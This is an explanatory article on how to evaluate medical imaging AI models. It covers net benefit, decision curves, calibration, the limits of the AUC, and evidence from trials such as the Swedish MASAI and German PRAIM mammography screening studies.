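Deciding whether 990 false alarms are too many for 90 cases requires a judgement about how bad a false alarm is. Net benefit makes that judgement explicit. It starts from p, the risk at which a referral becomes worthwhile. A doctor who would refer anyone with a risk of at least 10% is willing to refer nine people unnecessarily to catch one case. A false alarm then counts one ninth as much as a case found. For n people, with TP true positives and FP false positives,

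net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero. The table compares referring all 10,000 people with using the test that has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90.

| Risk at which referral is worthwhile (p) | False alarms accepted per case found | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of referring everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +0.004 | −0.042 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.002 | −0.100 |

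The test has the same AUC in both rows. At p = 5%, using it is as good as finding 38 of the cases with no false alarms, but at p = 10%, using it is worse than referring nobody.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a simple way to see why. If s is the share of people the test flags, the formula can be rearranged as

net benefit = s/(1 − p) × (positive predictive value − p)

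The test is therefore better than referring nobody only if its positive predictive value is higher than p. Here that value is 8.3%, so the test is better than referring nobody when p is 5% but not when p is 10%. By similar algebra, the test is better than referring everyone only if the disease rate among the people it doesn't flag is lower than p.

Doctors will disagree about p, so researchers usually calculate net benefit for a range of values and plot it. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes the resulting decision curve, which has p on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical one, with extra lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. For the two tests with the same one-point AUC, the curves would lead to these choices:

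| Risk at which referral is worthwhile (p) | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.07% | Refer everyone |
| 0.07% to 1% | Test with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70 |
| 1% to 12.4% | Test with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.95 |
| Above 12.4% | Refer nobody |

The two tests are equally good only at p = 1%, which is also the prevalence, and they have the same Youden index, 0.65. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that choosing a threshold by the Youden index implicitly assumes that the right threshold is the prevalence. They want doctors to set the threshold on medical grounds instead.

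One example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often choose advanced surgery when that risk is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Researchers asked clinicians in several countries what threshold was reasonable, and the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. At 40%, a surgeon would accept at most three unnecessary operations for every two on malignant tumours.

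A higher AUC makes a high net benefit possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves that, when net benefit is added up over a range of thresholds, the highest value a model could reach rises with its AUC, but the lowest doesn't depend on its AUC.

Net benefit also has a weakness, because it depends on the threshold p. Hoessly warns that it becomes arbitrary unless p reflects the harms and benefits of a particular action. For example, "refer to a specialist" could mean a phone call or a day of invasive tests, which need different values of p.

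### When the predicted risks are wrong

A decision at p = 5% also relies on the model being well calibrated, which means that about 5% of the people it gives a risk of 5% have the disease. The AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX prediction by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then be given a risk below 1%.

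Training on balanced data can cause this problem. Suppose developers used the balanced set to calculate the risks reported by the test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The test would report a 90% risk for everyone it flags and 10% for everyone else. Both figures would be correct in the balanced set, but in the screening population the true risks are 8.3% and 0.11%. A doctor who refers anyone with a risk of at least 5% and believes the reported risks would refer all 10,000 people, for a net benefit of −0.042. With the correct risks, the same doctor would refer only the 1,080 flagged people, for a net benefit of +0.004.

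This error is easy to fix if the prevalence is known. The balanced set had one healthy person per case and the screening population had 99, so the developer can divide the predicted odds by 99. A 90% risk is odds of 9 to 1, which becomes 1 to 11, or 8.3%. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays at 0.90.

Overestimating and underestimating risk can both do harm. Hoessly explains that if a model overestimates risk, people at low risk end up above the threshold p and lower the disease rate in the flagged group. If that rate falls below p, using the model is worse than treating nobody. If the model underestimates risk, people who need treatment end up below the threshold, and treating everyone may be better than using the model.

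A poorly calibrated model can still be useful. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted. Using the model still had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to all the women or to none of them, at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

Researchers seldom report calibration or the Brier score, which depends partly on calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences by the measures they reported. AUC was the most common measure at the health conference, while fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

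Flores and colleagues also show that the Brier score averages the losses from wrong decisions over every value of p from 0 to 1. Critics object that most of those values are irrelevant to any given decision, so Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

### A study in which the AUC and the diagnoses disagreed

Mallett and colleagues compared the AUC with sensitivity and specificity in a study of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel for polyps, which can turn into cancer. Ten radiologists each read scans from the same 107 patients, once with software that marked possible polyps and once without it, two months apart and in random order. A panel of experienced radiologists, who also had the colonoscopy reports, judged that 60 patients had polyps and 47 did not.

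The researchers then examined five of the ten radiologists in detail:

| Radiologist | Change in sensitivity with the software | Change in specificity | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | +4 points | Rose |
| 2 | +21 points | −15 points | Fell |
| 3 | +22 points | −11 points | Fell |
| 4 | +13 points | −4 points | Fell |
| 5 | +21 points | −8 points | Rose |

Radiologist 1 found no more patients with polyps than before but had one of the largest gains in AUC. Radiologist 4 found many more, with few extra false alarms, but their AUC fell.

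Part of the explanation is how the team had to calculate the AUC. Radiologists normally report whether they see a polyp, but an AUC needs a score for every patient, so the team asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 100. The radiologists rated only what they thought might be a polyp, and the team recorded a zero for patients without a rating. As a result, only 15% to 47% of the patients affected the shape of each radiologist's curve.

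False alarms were also rare, with a median of two per radiologist without the software, so the curve could depend on a couple of ratings. In one case, a radiologist rated two false alarms at 40 and 50, and the AUC was 0.84. When the researchers changed both ratings to 70, the AUC rose to 0.96. Raising a healthy patient's score can't put more pairs in the right order, so the increase must have come from the program that fitted a smooth curve through the few points. For radiologist 2, reading without the software, two such programs gave AUCs of 0.922 and 0.952, while counting correctly ordered pairs gave 0.737.

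These problems mostly affect studies of human readers, because a classifier scores every image and researchers can count the pairs directly. But many trials of imaging AI measure how well radiologists read with the AI's help, and those trials can have the same problems. The five radiologists are not a fair sample, because Mallett and colleagues chose them to illustrate the problems.

Defenders of the AUC say the results show only that the software made the radiologists more willing to report a polyp, which moves them along the same ROC curve without making them better at distinguishing patients with polyps from those without. Mallett and colleagues reply that a microscope also changes the threshold at which people can detect abnormal cells, and that nobody considers this irrelevant.

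Both points seem right, and net benefit can account for both. Among the 107 patients, radiologist 2 found about 13 more people with polyps and raised about seven more false alarms, which looks like a good trade. In a population where 1% have the disease, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would find 21 more cases and raise 1,485 more false alarms, or about 71 for each extra case. That would be worthwhile only if p were below about 1.4%.

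### How precise is the number?

An AUC varies by chance from one sample of patients to another, and a confidence interval shows by how much. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the interval's width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the width takes four times as many cases.

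The precision of an AUC depends mostly on the number of people in the smaller group. For an AUC of 0.90 measured on 100 diseased and 100 healthy people, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.023. Testing all 10,000 people in the screening population adds 9,800 healthy people but lowers the standard error only to 0.021. Either way, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.86 to 0.94. Halving its width would take about 400 diseased people, which means screening 40,000 people.

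Many studies are much too small for that precision. Of the conference papers on classification that Christodoulou and colleagues examined, 65% had a separate test set, and a quarter of those sets had 98 images or fewer.

Readers usually have to work out the margin of error for themselves. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) found that only one of the 221 segmentation papers from the same conference reported confidence intervals. More than half gave no measure of variability.

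The usual formulas for these confidence intervals aren't always reliable either. André and colleagues took the results of 19 models on each of 12 classification and 12 segmentation tasks, built a simulated population from each set of results, and drew thousands of samples from it. They knew the true value in each simulated population, so they could count how often an interval contained it. Depending on the task and the measure, intervals became reliable with a few dozen to several thousand cases.

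A confidence interval covers only chance variation among patients of the same kind. It doesn't show how well the model will work on a different scanner or in patients who are harder to diagnose.

### Who were the healthy people?

Parodi and colleagues state that the AUC is unaffected by prevalence only if the diseased and healthy people in the test are representative. This condition is easy to break because the healthy people who are easiest to recruit are often the easiest to classify.

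Suppose 900 of the 9,900 people without the disease have another condition that looks similar on a scan, and the other 9,000 have clear scans. A model ranks diseased people above those with clear scans 98% of the time, but above those with the similar condition only 60% of the time. Its AUC then depends on who is in the comparison group:

| People without the disease in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
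| Only those with clear scans | 0.98 |
| Everyone who comes for screening | 0.945 |
| Patients at a clinic where half have the similar condition | 0.79 |

Each figure is a weighted average of 0.98 and 0.60, and all three would be accurate measurements of the same model. The last is the most relevant to a specialist, who mainly sees patients with something wrong. The COVID-19 model that did best in Leeds likewise had a higher AUC once the researchers left out people with other kinds of pneumonia. A test set full of severe cases raises the AUC in the same way.

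### Better than what?

A model can have a positive net benefit and still be worse than the care patients already get. Suppose radiologists already read every scan in the screening population, find 80 of the 100 cases and raise 300 false alarms, which gives them a one-point AUC of 0.885. The model finds 90 cases and has a higher one-point AUC of 0.90, but it raises 990 false alarms.

At p = 5%, the radiologists have a higher net benefit than the model (0.0064 versus 0.0038), even though a paper could truthfully report that the model has a higher AUC and finds more cancers. The model finds ten more cancers but raises 690 more false alarms, so replacing the radiologists with it would make sense only if p were below about 1.4%.

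Hospitals are more likely to add the model than to replace the radiologists, so its value depends on how many cases it finds that they miss. If the model's 90 cases include all 80 that the radiologists found, it can add at most ten. If the two miss different cases, it could add up to 20. Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart from two separate AUCs, so they have to test the radiologists and the model on the same patients and compare their answers case by case.

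*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, tells them to ask first what decision an AI tool changes. If a model isn't tied to a decision, it has no threshold probability p, so nobody can calculate its net benefit. The guide also tells clinicians to ask what the study compares the tool with: "Standard of care, an older score, or nothing at all."

### The case for the AUC

None of this makes the AUC a bad measure. It measures how well a model ranks patients, and much of the criticism comes from people using it for other purposes.

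A developer comparing ten network designs early on may not know which hospital will use the model, what will happen to flagged patients or how common the disease will be. Any threshold would be a guess, and the AUC doesn't need one. Using the AUC also lets researchers test on a convenient mix of patients. If both groups are representative, a test set of 100 diseased and 100 healthy people gives the same AUC on average as the full 10,000, but the positive predictive value is 90% in the test set and 8.3% in the full 10,000.

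Some researchers argue that the AUC is misleading for rare diseases and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is positive predictive value and recall is sensitivity. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the AUPRC was better when one category is rare. Of these, 167 cited nothing to support the claim, and 135 of the rest cited only papers that didn't make it.

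McDermott and colleagues compared how much each measure rises when a model corrects one mistake, meaning a healthy person ranked just above a diseased one. The screening population has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs of a diseased and a healthy person, so correcting any such mistake raises the AUC by 1/990,000. The AUPRC rises more if the mistake was among the highest scores, which is useful to a chemist who can afford to test only the most promising molecules. In cancer screening, the worst mistakes are the cancers with low scores, and correcting those raises the AUPRC least.

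They also found that the AUPRC can favour one group of patients over another. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other had the condition. Choosing models by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the first group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment it made the ranking within the second group worse. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking within both groups. On real datasets, the effect was weaker and appeared mainly where prevalence differed most between the groups.

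*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes, from simulations and a real example, that the ROC curve is robust when one category is rare. A model can still have a high AUC and a low positive predictive value, because the two measure different things.

Flores and colleagues describe another use for the AUC. A hospital with a fixed number of intensive care beds needs to choose the patients at highest risk, whatever their exact risks are, so the order of the scores matters most. The AUC is a reasonable summary if the number of beds isn't known in advance. For most diagnoses, though, referring one patient doesn't prevent referring another, so Flores and colleagues recommend measures based on the risks themselves.

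Researchers agree less about using only part of the ROC curve. Cabitza and colleagues suggest choosing models by a local AUC, or by average net benefit, over the thresholds that matter to doctors. Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUC, arguing that a rule such as "sensitivity must be at least 90%" corresponds to very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. Net benefit avoids this problem because it starts from the threshold.

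### Which measures should researchers report?

The review by Van Calster and colleagues is the most detailed guidance on this question. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. It covers 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, in five groups:

| Group | Question | Number of measures | Example |
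|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do diseased people get higher scores than healthy ones? | 3 | AUC |
| Calibration | Do the predicted risks match what happened? | 6 | Observed cases divided by predicted cases |
| Overall performance | How close are the predictions to the outcomes? | 9 | Brier score |
| Classification | How many people fall on the right side of the threshold? | 11 | Sensitivity, F1 score |
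| Clinical utility | Do decisions improve, given the harm of each error? | 3 | Net benefit |

The researchers judged each measure on two criteria. The first is whether it is "proper", meaning that no set of incorrect risk estimates can be expected to score better than the true risks. Accuracy is not proper at most thresholds. In Leeds, for instance, a program that called every X-ray negative would have had higher accuracy than all ten COVID-19 models.

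The second criterion is that a measure should either describe the predictions alone or fully account for the consequences of errors, without mixing the two. The F1 score is the only one of the 32 measures that fails both criteria. It leaves out the healthy people whom the model correctly doesn't flag, which implies a judgement about the consequences of errors that nobody has made. The claim that CheXNet matched radiologists at detecting pneumonia relied on F1 scores.

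Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. The guidance recommends that every study report four things:

- the AUC;
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed rates;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for people with and without the disease.

Researchers may add sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as description, but not in place of these four. Van Calster and colleagues keep the AUC on the list but state that no AUC is high enough to make a model useful on its own.

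The guidance is expert opinion, and Andrew Vickers, who co-wrote it, helped invent decision curves, so its support for net benefit is not surprising. But its arguments can be checked with simple arithmetic. A more practical problem is that the guidance assumes a model predicts risks, while many image classifiers return uncalibrated scores. Developers would have to convert those scores into risks before they could draw a meaningful decision curve.

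All four items can come from stored images. Asare, who drew decision curves for brain tumour classifiers, cautions that such a curve doesn't show that patients do better when doctors follow the model. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after a hospital adopts it and still make outcomes worse. If a model predicts that a treatment won't help certain patients, doctors may withhold it, and the patients' poor results will then make the prediction look accurate.

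## Do accurate models help patients?

A correct score helps a patient only if someone takes an image good enough to grade and the score reaches a doctor in time. The doctor then has to act on it, the next test has to confirm it, and there has to be a treatment that works better when started earlier.

Suppose again that 10,000 people come for screening and a model could catch 12 cases that the radiologists would miss. Two of the 12 have images too blurred for the software to grade, leaving ten. The radiologists dismiss the alerts for half of those, leaving five. One of those five people never comes back for the follow-up scan, so doctors find four extra cases. If earlier treatment changes the outcome for one in four, the model has helped one person. Everyone with a false alarm goes through the same tests without benefiting.

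A model's AUC on stored images doesn't measure whether it helps patients. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, argues that most studies measure only technical performance, and that far fewer examine whether a tool fits into the working day or changes treatment. For example, software that detects bleeding on a brain scan can move that scan to the top of the radiologist's list, but if the radiologist would have opened it two minutes later anyway, the scan is read only two minutes sooner.

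### What researchers had tested by 2019

Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, searched for studies from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning models with doctors on medical images. They found 81 non-randomised studies. Nine were prospective, and six of those tested the model in real clinical care.

The median study compared the model with only four experts, and the reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias. Even so, 61 of the abstracts described the AI as at least as good as the doctors. In seven papers, the researchers wrote that doctors could already use the model in practice, but only two of those teams had tested it prospectively in a real clinic.

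The search also found ten registered randomised trials, two of them with published results. One enrolled 350 children at eye clinics in China and compared an AI system with senior consultants in diagnosing cataracts and recommending surgery or follow-up. The AI got 87% of the diagnoses and 71% of the treatment recommendations right, compared with 99% and 97% for the consultants. In an earlier test without randomisation, the same AI had scored 98% on diagnosis and 93% on treatment.

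The AI's specificity for treatment was 44%, so it presumably recommended surgery for more than half of the children who didn't need it. But a clinic that measured only speed and satisfaction would have considered it a success, because it took 2.8 minutes to reach a diagnosis instead of 8.5 and patients were slightly more satisfied with it.

The other trial had a better result. It enrolled 1,058 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for polyps in the bowel with a camera. For some, software analyzed the video and raised an alert whenever it detected a polyp. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 29% of the patients with the software and 20% of those without it.

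Few patients miss treatment after a polyp is found during a colonoscopy, because the doctor can usually remove it on the spot. However, doctors also found more hyperplastic polyps, which seldom become cancer, with the software (114) than without it (52). The doctors knew when they had the software, which may have made them look harder, so the same team began a second trial with a sham version. Finding more adenomas and hyperplastic polyps does not show how many people avoided bowel cancer. Most later trials in medical AI have had the same limitation.

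### Computer-aided mammography

Before deep learning, mammography went through something similar with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious spots so the radiologist could decide whether they needed a closer look. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising results on test sets. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

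Evidence from ordinary practice came after most of the money had been committed. Seven American facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, and researchers compared their screening results before and after:

| Measure | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
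| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |

The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because the facilities saw only 156 women with cancer after they adopted the software. The increase in biopsies was far too large to be due to chance.

NEJM Clinician summarises a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres between 1998 and 2006. At the 25 centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change.

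Defenders of CAD argued that radiologists needed time to get used to it, so researchers studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when it was familiar. The 271 radiologists read 495,818 examinations with CAD and 129,807 without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations in both groups. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. By then CAD cost Americans more than $400 million a year.

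The facilities were not randomly assigned to use CAD, so differences between the centres or their patients may have hidden a small benefit. But a large benefit would be hard to miss in this many mammograms.

### Google's eye software in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Google researchers put a deep learning system into 11 Thai clinics, where nurses photograph the patients' eyes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, and found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' workflow.

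Image quality matters because a patient whose photograph the software can't grade still needs to be screened. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective Thai study published in 2022, an ungradable image was one reason to refer a patient to a specialist. The study included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software read the photographs on the spot, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution.

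The software remained accurate in working clinics, where it recognised sight-threatening retinopathy with 94.7% accuracy. The specialists who checked the images were 93.5% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

The clinics referred 2,412 of the patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. At that rate, screening the 2.7 million people the ministry wants to reach each year would produce about 850,000 referrals, or roughly 570 for each of Thailand's 1,500 ophthalmologists. Software that reads photographs instantly can't shorten the wait for an appointment, and may lengthen it. The study measured the accuracy of the readings, not how many patients received treatment or kept their sight.

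Prospective studies have also measured the accuracy of other retinal systems. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, the first system cleared for sale in the United States had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in 900 primary care patients. British researchers later tested another system on 30,000 consecutive patients at three screening centres.

### The Swedish mammography trial

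The strongest evidence that imaging AI can help comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women aged 40 to 74 at four sites in southwest Sweden either to have two radiologists read their routine mammogram, as is standard in Europe, or to have staff use AI to help decide who would read it.

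In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. The table combines the two reports.

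| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, cancers in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings. False alarms, counted as women called back minus cancers found, were nearly equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without it. The net benefit of the AI strategy at screening was therefore higher at any reasonable threshold.

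The increase in cancers found was too large to be chance, but that alone doesn't prove that patients benefited. Some cancers in situ, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, would never cause trouble. Finding one of these harmless growths is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. About half of the extra cancers in situ were high-grade, the type most likely to become dangerous.

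Interval cancers are a better test because they tend to be aggressive, and a screening method that finds dangerous cancers earlier should leave fewer to appear between screenings. The researchers had planned to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20% compared with standard reading. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The plausible range for that ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, with the upper end just under the limit of 1.20.

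The 12% difference could be due to chance. The range of plausible effects includes an 18% increase, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The AI group also had fewer aggressive interval cancers (43 against 59), which is encouraging but could be chance too. News coverage has nonetheless treated the 12% difference as an established reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI-supported mammography cuts cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

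Gommers and colleagues counted all the cancers found at screening or in the next two years, and calculated sensitivity as the share that screening had caught. Sensitivity was 80.5% (338 of 420) in the AI group and 73.8% (262 of 355) in the other, a statistically significant difference.

Finding harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the rise came from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the fall in interval cancers.

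After two years, doctors had found 65 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, although the women were randomly assigned and both groups should have started with about the same number. Undetected cancers in the other group probably account for much of the difference. Some of the extra cancers may also be growths that would never have caused symptoms. The next screening rounds should help show how much of the difference each explains, because earlier detection would leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group. The published results don't yet include those rounds, the cost-effectiveness of the method or deaths from breast cancer.

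MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It compared AI-supported screening with reading by two people. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to eliminate in those cases. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results when its final findings came out.

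### Germany's screening programme

PRAIM, a German study, tested a different program in far more women but without randomisation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study involved 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Three of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

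Two radiologists read each mammogram, and both chose for every examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their ordinary one. An examination went into the AI group if at least one of them used Vara's viewer.

The software tagged the examinations that looked least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's list. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% or so. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

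The radiologists could choose which viewer to use, and some preferred the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal and their ordinary viewer for the others, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a convenient zoom. As a result, more of the cancers ended up in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given the pair of radiologists and the software's prediction, and giving the most weight to examinations about equally likely to be in either group.

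| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The results depend heavily on the correction, which more than doubled the difference in cancers found and turned a higher call-back rate into a slightly lower one. The researchers checked it by running the same analysis on a comparison in which the AI could have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, close to the expected zero. But the plausible range ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the main result of 17.6% more cancers could still be somewhat biased.

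The 204 cancers that doctors found after a radiologist accepted a safety-net alert are more direct evidence, because the radiologist had first judged each mammogram to be clear. Of the 204, 142 were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

Most of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ. Their rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in MASAI. The researchers were still waiting for data on interval cancers, which take two to three years to collect. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half of those they saw, and the researchers don't know how many of these were cancers.

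### Brain scans and spinal fractures

For most other kinds of scan, it is harder to tell whether AI helps patients. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, collected published failures, which they defined as AI doing worse than radiologists or adding costs and delays. Their search was not systematic, and they note that researchers and journals tend not to publish failures.

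Software that looks for fractures on spinal CT scans often did worse than the radiologists overall, but it caught most of the fractures they missed. It made mistakes more often in older patients and in those with old fractures or bony spurs. A hospital might still want such a tool as a second look if its radiologists have time to dismiss the false alarms, but it would be wrong to let the software clear scans that no radiologist has read.

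For brain scans, accuracy depended on the type and number of bleeds and on whether the patient had already had brain surgery. A single accuracy figure for "brain haemorrhage" is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for an individual patient. Software can also cause delays. Navarro-Ballester notes that many AI tools run as separate applications outside the radiologist's usual software, which takes extra time on every scan.

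### Can doctors trust the software too much?

Automation bias, or trusting software too readily, can make a fairly accurate program harmful. Early mammography software is a good case for studying this bias because, between 2003 and 2009, 107 radiologists read some mammograms with computer-aided detection and others without it. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without the software removes differences in skill between radiologists.

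When these radiologists used CAD, their odds of catching a cancer were about half (0.53 times) their odds without it. A radiologist who catches 87% of cancers without CAD would catch about 78% with it. The estimate is imprecise, so the true drop could be much larger or close to zero.

A likely explanation is that radiologists took the absence of a mark as reassurance. CAD was meant to add to what they saw, but a reader who expects it to mark anything suspicious may search unmarked areas less carefully. The comparison can't prove this, since it didn't record how the radiologists looked at the images, and they may have used CAD for different kinds of patients.

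PRAIM's safety net avoids part of the problem because the radiologist has to reach a verdict before any alert appears. The "normal" tag lacks this safeguard because the radiologist sees it before reaching a verdict. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on examinations that the software had neither tagged nor flagged. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the tag may be beneficial if it discourages unnecessary call-backs.

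It might also discourage necessary ones. The software made a prediction for every examination, including those in the comparison group, where nobody saw it. Among the examinations it classified as normal, doctors found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group, where the tag was visible (1.3 per 10,000), and 25 in 107,164 women in the comparison group (2.3 per 10,000).

There were so few cancers that the gap could be due to chance, and the radiologists' choice of viewer may have contributed. In both groups, they sent about 5% of these women to a consensus meeting with colleagues, so the tag doesn't seem to have made them less willing to raise a suspicion. Even if automation bias caused the whole gap, it would account for about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts.

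### How an accurate model can do harm

Doctors can also follow an accurate model exactly and leave patients worse off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of palliative radiotherapy for advanced cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most.

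To see what happens to the AUC, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, for which radiotherapy makes no difference to survival, and 100 have fast-growing tumours, for which it does.

| | Before the model (everyone treated) | After the model (only slow-growing tumours treated) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
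| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model causes 20 deaths within six months, and its AUC goes up. It predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly, and withholding treatment makes them do worse. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. They assume that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, that they now treat only patients with a good predicted outcome, and that the treatment never does harm. Under these assumptions, the AUC stays the same or rises, however good or bad the model was originally. If doctors used to treat everyone, the new policy harms patients who lose a useful treatment, but if they used to treat no one, it helps the patients it selects. A rising AUC therefore doesn't show whether the policy is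 harmful or helpful.

If doctors give more treatment to the patients at highest risk and the treatment works, a model's AUC can fall even though patients are better off.

Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40% of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But a hospital might attribute the gap to sicker patients and update the model to predict 20%, which would make the harm look normal. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it hasn't changed outcomes, so it was not useful for the decision.

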